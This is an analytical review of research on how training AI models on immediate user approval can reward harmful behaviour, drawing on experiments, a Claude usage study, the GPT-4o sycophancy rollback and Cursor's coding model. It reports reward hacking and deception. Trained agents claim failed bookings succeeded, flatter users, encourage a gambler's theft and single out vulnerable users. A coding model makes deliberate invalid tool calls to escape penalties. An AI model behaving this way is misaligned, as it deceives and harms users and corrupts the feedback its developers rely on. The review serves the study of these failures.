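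*RLHS* appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but no other group seems to have published a replication. Its evidence comes from small models and payoffs the researchers constructed. In the human study, the replies were fixed in advance, participants weren't spending their own money, and half of them finished within five minutes. The "long-term" outcome was one fact about a product, revealed moments after the decision. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a longer delay with real users. Eight people rated chatbot answers twice, about two days apart, producing 71 pairs of ratings, and most changes in trust were downward.

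The shopping tasks also avoided a problem with rare harms. Suppose a simulator correctly gives a 2% chance that a stomach pain is serious. Reassurance is worth 1 if the pain isn't serious and −200 if it is, while a recommendation to see a doctor is worth 0 either way. Reassurance is worth about −3 on average, so the recommendation is better.

But if each comparison shows the evaluator a single simulated future, reassurance wins 98 times out of 100. The usual formula for learning a reward from comparisons, with β = 1, would then score reassurance about 3.9 points higher. The comparisons record how often reassurance loses, but not how bad the outcome is when it does. More comparisons wouldn't correct this, even with a perfect simulator. The evaluator would have to see the whole range of possible outcomes before choosing, or give each outcome a numerical value that the developer can average.

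## How optimisation enlarges a small error in the signal

A signal that leaves out late and hidden consequences can still be a good guide to most answers, but it becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to pick one answer out of many. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the signal overrates it, and the top-scoring answers are usually both good and overrated. The more answers the developer picks from, the more the signal tends to overrate the chosen one.

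Optimisation enlarges small errors in the signal, which is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law about measures that become targets. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the early score S follows a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two thirds of answers score between −1 and 1. Each answer also has a late cost that nobody can see yet:

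late cost = b × S + noise

The noise averages zero and is unrelated to S, the early score. The average increase in delayed harm for each extra point of early score is b. An answer's true value is its early score minus its delayed harm, so answers with early score S have an average true value of (1 − b) × S.

The best of 10 answers scores about 1.54 on average, and the best of 100 about 2.51. Multiplying these scores by 1 − b gives the true value of the winning answer. The last column instead assumes that answers have no later loss up to a score of 2, then lose 3 points for every point above 2.

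| Answers to pick from | Winner's score | True value, b = 0.5 | True value, b = 1.3 | True value, cost only above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.46 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.97 | −0.48 |

With b = 0.5, half of each early gain is lost later, but picking from more answers still helps. With b = 1.3, the later loss is larger than the early gain, so going from 10 answers to 100 raises the score by almost a point but lowers the true value from −0.46 to −0.75.

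With b = 1.3, however, high-scoring answers are worse on average even before any selection. This would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which requires that the signal correlate with the true reward in ordinary behaviour and that optimising the signal then lower the true reward.

The last column fits that definition. In ordinary data, score and true value have a correlation of 0.97, and only about 2% of answers score above 2. But 21% of winners score above 2 when they are picked from 10 answers, and 90% do when they are picked from 100. Reassurance could work like this. Calming a worried patient is good up to a point, but the most calming answer may be that they can ignore the pain.

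The two bad signals also differ in how easily a developer could catch them. If b = 1.3, following up a large enough random sample of ordinary answers would show that the better-liked ones turned out worse. With the signal in the last column, a random sample of 100 answers would contain about two that score above 2, and the other 98 would make the signal look excellent. To catch this error, the developer would have to follow up the answers that selection picks.

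*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four patterns that earlier theory allows as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The table shows the first three. An imperfect signal doesn't have to produce any particular pattern.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose instead that the score is the true value plus an independent error, such as a tired rater's slips. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the result for normal distributions. If the true value and the error both average zero, then the expected true value of an answer with score S is

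S × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is real, which gives the same numbers as the b = 0.5 column. A larger error makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so an independent error of this type corresponds to a b below 1 and slows improvement without reversing it.

This depends on extreme errors being rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often. With such errors, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, so it is weak evidence that the answer is good. The paper proves that as selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected answer can fall back to what it would be without selection.

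The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model may not stop optimisation from enlarging errors in the reward signal. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high average reward from a few rare outputs while barely changing the rest of its behaviour. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors in those scores are light-tailed too. They add that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

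### Overoptimised reward models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure when optimising a learned reward starts to do harm. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score throughout.

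The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

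Independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for drift worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

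Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. In a simplified model of training, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Allowing more drift than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this result about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √log M. Over that range √log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data gives a fairly modest improvement. The same pattern held when they made about a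 third of the labels wrong. They compare the process to picking the best of many normally distributed numbers from noisy comparisons, which is close to the calculation above.

A rise and fall also occurs with other training methods and signals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when a judge model scored answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

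In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning got worse almost immediately. Its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

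A common response is to retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

None of these experiments measured late consequences, because a gold model scores the text of an answer as soon as it exists. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also doesn't cover labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. The gold score can therefore improve with more data while the late outcomes stay the same or get worse.

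### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies can also train directly on their users' approval, which costs them nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and repeated the following steps until the reward stopped rising:

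1. The model replies to 160 opening messages, with a second round of messages in some settings.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The 10 conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up and the 10 with the lowest as thumbs-down.
4. A training algorithm called KTO makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

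They did this in four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a problem such as gambling or drug use, and approve of replies that encourage them to continue.
- **Booking assistance.** Users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always returns an error, which they can't see.
- **Action advice.** Users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
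- **Political questions.** Users reveal their political views and approve of agreement.

The starting model mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was considering stealing medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan, and advised watching the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

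The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, a clear case of deceptive inflation. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details. It also tried to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Each of these replies avoided the low rating it usually got for admitting the error.

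### Targeting a small minority

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. One group approved of harmful encouragement, and the model received notes suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other group approved of good advice, and their notes described them as independent.

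Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This policy earns the most reward because it gives each group what it approves of. It also makes the harm hard to find. A random check of 100 conversations would include about two with vulnerable users, and the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

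The model could tell the two groups apart even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the notes about character. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It often made mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

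### Safety training and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that is still harmful.

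They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

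With filtering, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge had access to the failed tool call and was instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. It still missed many of these replies, probably because changing the subject with a question about the weather looks harmless. The filter acted as a second imperfect signal, and training led the assistant to replies that did well on both signals.

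### The objection that the users were simulated

Language models simulated all the users in this experiment, and the researchers designed many of them to reward bad behaviour. One could therefore object that the model learned only what the researchers set it up to learn.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings. They say their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. Their main defence of the simulation is the 2% result. If such a small minority is enough for manipulation to emerge, the simulation has to resemble only a few real users, and it is plausible that a few people do reward harmful replies. They also argue that repeating the training with real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They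 cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as human evidence, although Chandna and colleagues have since disputed its question-answering half.

The reply is convincing but limited. The booking result hardly depends on gullible users, since anyone who can't see the tool call could believe the booking went through. But the researchers tested the 2% case only in therapy talk, where the two groups differed in a way the model could detect. Real vulnerable users would also have to be recognisable from what they write or from what the chatbot remembers about them. That seems likely for at least some of them, but we can't tell from the experiment how many.

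Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In exploratory runs, the researchers optimised over up to 10 turns of conversation and saw no more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve.

### Whether larger models are safer

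In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each setting rewarded harmful or sycophantic replies. The researchers measured how much worse each model treated those users than the others.

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). When the researchers told the models in the advice setting that they were therapy chatbots, the correlation disappeared. The larger models seem to have responded more strongly to an explicit reason for caution, but they were also better at identifying users who wanted approval and giving it to them.

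Safety training reduced exploitation in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method also helped. It compares five replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the best 10 of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data.

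All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that current methods such as RLHF may reward models for manipulating users.

Eshuijs and colleagues found that scores before training on most of the safety benchmarks they examined did not predict which models would become exploitative, though a sycophancy benchmark did in the advice setting. In the therapy-talk setting, the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated both groups of users equally well at first. The 4-billion-parameter model still did so for the first half of training, but then became more exploitative than the two smallest models.

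## Evidence from personal, medical and other high-stakes advice

Language models played the users in most of the experiments above, so those experiments don't show how real people rate advice that harms them. The largest source of evidence on this is a study of Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often the assistant could lead people astray. They also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations to find out whether users liked it when that happened.

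### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

The researchers looked for three things an assistant can distort:

- a belief, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on them
- a value judgement, for example by pronouncing a partner "toxic" before the user has worked out what they want from the relationship
- an action, for example by writing a romantic message that the user sends word for word

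A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured whether a conversation could plausibly lead to a distortion. They separately counted conversations in which the user's messages indicated that a distortion had already happened.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be about 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development.

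The ratings were thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from late 2024 to late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the assistant could distort | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Value judgements | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |
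| Actions | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |

The pattern was much the same across topics. A company that trained on these clicks alone would therefore tend to reinforce such answers.

### Regret and continued belief

Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote learns the result when the recipient replies. In the study's summaries, such users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The harm came after the advice, but the user saw it and blamed the advice, and the rating fell. A developer could capture a late consequence like this by asking for the rating later, just as ratings in the Princeton shopping study fell once buyers learned what they had bought.

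Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, but most of these users still believed the theory. They could see what they had lost but not that the belief behind it was false, so they had no reason to lower their rating. Because the mistake is hidden from them, asking again a month later might produce another thumbs-up.

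Part of this contrast comes from how the classifier recognised each case. It treated regret as one sign of a distorted action, so the low ratings there are unsurprising. Signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people are more likely to make. The size of the gap therefore means little. But the study did find satisfied users who had acted on false beliefs, and no one would notice the problem from their ratings.

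The evidence is also limited because the study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. People who regret following advice but never reopen the chat don't appear in the data, so Sharma and colleagues treat their rates of completed distortions (0.048% of the December conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions) as lower bounds. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer. People who come for validation may rate generously whatever answer they get.

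Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. Training on approval could cause this, but so could changes in who rates conversations or in how much raters reveal about themselves. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

### What a preference model does with the same answers

Developers don't usually train on raw clicks alone. They often use a preference model, another name for the reward model in RLHF, which also learns from more careful comparisons. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models shared the users' taste:

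1. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one.
2. Another Claude model wrote 32 answers to each.
3. A grader marked which answers supported the distortion, for instance by making a moral decision for the user.
4. The preference model picked its favourite from larger and larger groups of answers.

The share of distorting answers among the winners hardly changed as the groups grew. It should have risen if the preference model favoured such answers. This is evidence against the idea that any training on human preferences pushes a model towards misleading people. But the preference model also did little to discourage distorting answers, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

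The result comes from artificial prompts and a noisy grader, which sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Picking from at most 32 answers is probably weaker optimisation than a full training run, so a small bias in the preference model could have a larger effect in practice.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

The Claude study was observational, so it couldn't establish what the assistant's answers caused. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on sycophancy, one common type of bad advice, which is excessive agreement or flattery. In these experiments, it meant telling people they had acted rightly.

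The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models did this. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

The paper's best-known figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans, is almost certainly a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. For general advice questions, the paper gives the gap as 48% and labels its chart with differences from a human rate of 39%. It labels the Reddit results the same way, but there the human rate is 0%, so a ratio can't be calculated. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time on the general questions, compared with about 58% if the 48% were a ratio.

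Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that either approved or disapproved. The table gives the effect of approval relative to disapproval.

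| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, willingness to repair fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

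People still rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

Participants reported their intentions shortly after reading the advice, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later made up with the other person. The study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, because outsiders had already judged who was at fault, but participants had nothing at stake in them.

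The advice also affects the other person in the conflict, who never sees the conversation and can't rate it. Flattering replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. Even a rating collected a year later would come only from the user. *Tailored to you* cites later experiments in which longer exposure to flattering advice affected people's social satisfaction, so some of the harm may eventually reach the user too.

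### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' approval directly in training an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

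OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, much like the one Williams and colleagues had simulated. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A new signal doesn't have to dominate the total to have this effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the clicks have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

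3w > 2(1 − w),

which means any w above 0.4.

OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users before release. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. The results were good, but the test relied on the same kind of information as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

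This is good evidence that favourable ratings can lead a company to release a worse model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, since OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report what would have happened without that signal. OpenAI spotted the failure within days because the flattery in the replies was obvious, but subtly worse advice would have been harder to catch.

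OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests looked good.

### Asking people again weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured some later outcomes. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

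By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. Right after the conversation, they reported slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who followed the personal advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the content of the personal advice may have had little effect.

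In this trial, the early measurement made personal advice look worse than the later one did, so the error from measuring too early doesn't always favour the more harmful option. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment in 2024 in which one of two groups grew more attached to an AI and more satisfied with it, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependency. Researchers surveyed participants again a year later, because five weeks may be too short for dependency to develop.

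The trial by Luettgau and colleagues doesn't rule out rare harms. About 2,000 participants received personal advice, so a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would have affected about two of them. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, and each participant had only one conversation.

Their figure for how many people follow advice relies on self-reports. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) instead recorded the choices of 400 people in an experiment on pension investments. Each extra unit of distance between a participant's initial portfolio and the recommended one predicted 0.925 extra units of distance at the end, which suggests that the recommendation did not move people much. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but people may overstate how closely they follow advice.

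### Good medical answers and poor decisions

The value of a model's medical advice depends on what the patient tells it and what they take away from its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both in a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. A separate group of doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

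The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 people. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
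|---|---|
| Model answers after reading the full scenario | 90.8–99.2%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person began with an incomplete description of their symptoms, and they added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models mentioned about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and participants were not much better at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

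The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions than the people using the models. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

A developer who grades a model's answers to complete medical cases, but never watches real people use the model, would miss nearly all the errors that arise when users leave out or misunderstand information. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the medical conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

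Simulated patients didn't solve the problem, because language models playing the participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. How well the models did in a given scenario also had no clear relationship to how well people did in it. This weakens the case for training an adviser on simulated users, at least in medicine. The simulated shoppers in the Princeton study matched people's purchases much better, but they had far less to describe than the simulated patients did.

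The trial used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but don't know whether people using them will make better decisions. The participants were not ill, and the researchers compared their answers with doctors' judgements rather than tracking anyone's health. The trial therefore can't show how often a patient like the one with stomach pain gets a late diagnosis after a reassuring answer.

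### Financial and legal advice

There is very little evidence on how AI financial advice turns out. The closest is a simulation described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. Researchers asked people to write their own questions about saving and investing, collected the AI models' answers, and simulated the lifetime results of following them. The advice would bring most people closer to what standard economic models recommend, but it was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income and how to draw down savings in retirement.

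Stanford's business school reports that many of the simulated users retired with more than $1 million, while about 40% of the people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the advice, because the simulated users always followed it and real people may not. It still suggests that the models can give good financial advice. But people might not like being told to save more, and the simulation doesn't measure whether they would give such advice a thumbs-up.

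For legal advice, no study seems to follow users through to the result of a dispute or court case. Luettgau and colleagues cite earlier work that often found problems with the accuracy and fairness of the answers. A user could be satisfied for months with a wrong answer about a filing deadline, then lose the case because of it, and no published data show how often this happens.

### Alignment myopia

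Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), of Google Research and Google DeepMind, build a general argument from findings like these in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing narrowly on what users prefer now and paying too little attention to later effects. Like Anderson and colleagues, they criticize immediate ratings, but they put more weight on repeated use. They argue that its effects build up over time in people's skills, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. Some habits that feel helpful each time do harm when repeated, as when a student lets the assistant do all the work that would have taught them something. Denton and colleagues conclude that developers need signals that cover whole conversations, months and years.

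The claim most open to dispute is that such harm builds up. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. But they also cite work in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and they accept that model behaviour is one of many causes. The trials that followed people for weeks found little lasting change on average. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what developers fail to measure, since how much harm results is still largely unknown.

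Denton and colleagues also warn against simply choosing a longer-term measure. Early recommender systems, which chose what people saw on social media and video sites, maximised clicks. Platforms later switched to long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. Someone who has become dependent on a service also keeps coming back. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction could have a similar problem, because a user with a false belief can stay satisfied for years.

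### The objection from paternalism

If developers stop relying on what people prefer now, somebody has to decide what is good for them. A person who asks for comfort after an argument may know that comfort won't settle it and want it anyway. A company that trains its assistant to withhold comfort for the user's long-term benefit replaces the user's judgement with its own. Denton and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values, rather than replace present preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. This would make the paternalism visible but wouldn't remove it.

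Sharma and colleagues avoid part of the problem by judging an assistant against the user's own values. They argue that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. By this standard, a message is a failure if its sender regrets it. The standard is harder to apply to people who never regret a false belief, since someone else has to decide that the belief is false. The objection to overriding the user's judgment seems weak when the belief concerns a plain fact, such as whether the police are following someone, because correcting it leaves the person free to choose what to do. The objection is much stronger when the question is whether to leave a partner.

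People may also prefer flattery because they mistake it for an impartial opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted an impartial opinion, a candid assistant would serve that preference better. But some people may want agreement even when they know that is what they are getting, and Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

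Waiting for people's later preferences doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the assistant may have changed those preferences, as when it persuades the shopper that they don't need 8K. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade.

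## Evidence from long-running agents

Early measurements are easier to compare with later or more thorough ones for software than for advice, which leaves little to test afterwards. Code stays in the project, so researchers can run more tests on it, show it to the project's maintainers, or have an agent keep building on it.

### Training a coding model on live use

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs benchmarks to catch serious deterioration and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, and most feedback arrives within an hour of the suggested edit.

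The advantage is that nobody has to simulate the user. A training program can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but a simulated programmer always differs somewhat from a real one. Cursor tested the method on live users of Composer 1.5 and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
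| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Whether an edit persists is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because some users accept an edit and soon undo it. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting or what the rates were before, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The quick repair in the earlier example works now but needs extra maintenance for a year, and it could still improve the first two measures.

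Waiting longer for feedback would also make the training data out of date. Jackson and colleagues want nearly all of the data to come from the current version of the model, because data from older versions makes over-optimisation more likely. With a release every five hours, a reward that took 30 days to arrive would apply to a model 144 versions old.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

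Composer learned to exploit two gaps in this reward. One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a task with probability p. An honest attempt is then worth

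p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. A discarded example is worth 0, so a broken call looks better whenever p is below 0.5. Discarding an example doesn't directly make broken calls more likely. But each failed attempt made valid calls on similar tasks less likely, which probably left more probability for broken ones.

The users could see that Composer had failed, but the training program received no record of the failure. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. A broken call then earns −1 in the calculation above, so an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

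The other gap concerned edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't lose that part by asking a question instead, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. The reward didn't account for the delay this caused, so it never discouraged another question. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem by monitoring that share and changed the reward function, though they don't say how. Penalising every question would have been a poor fix, because an ambiguous request does call for one.

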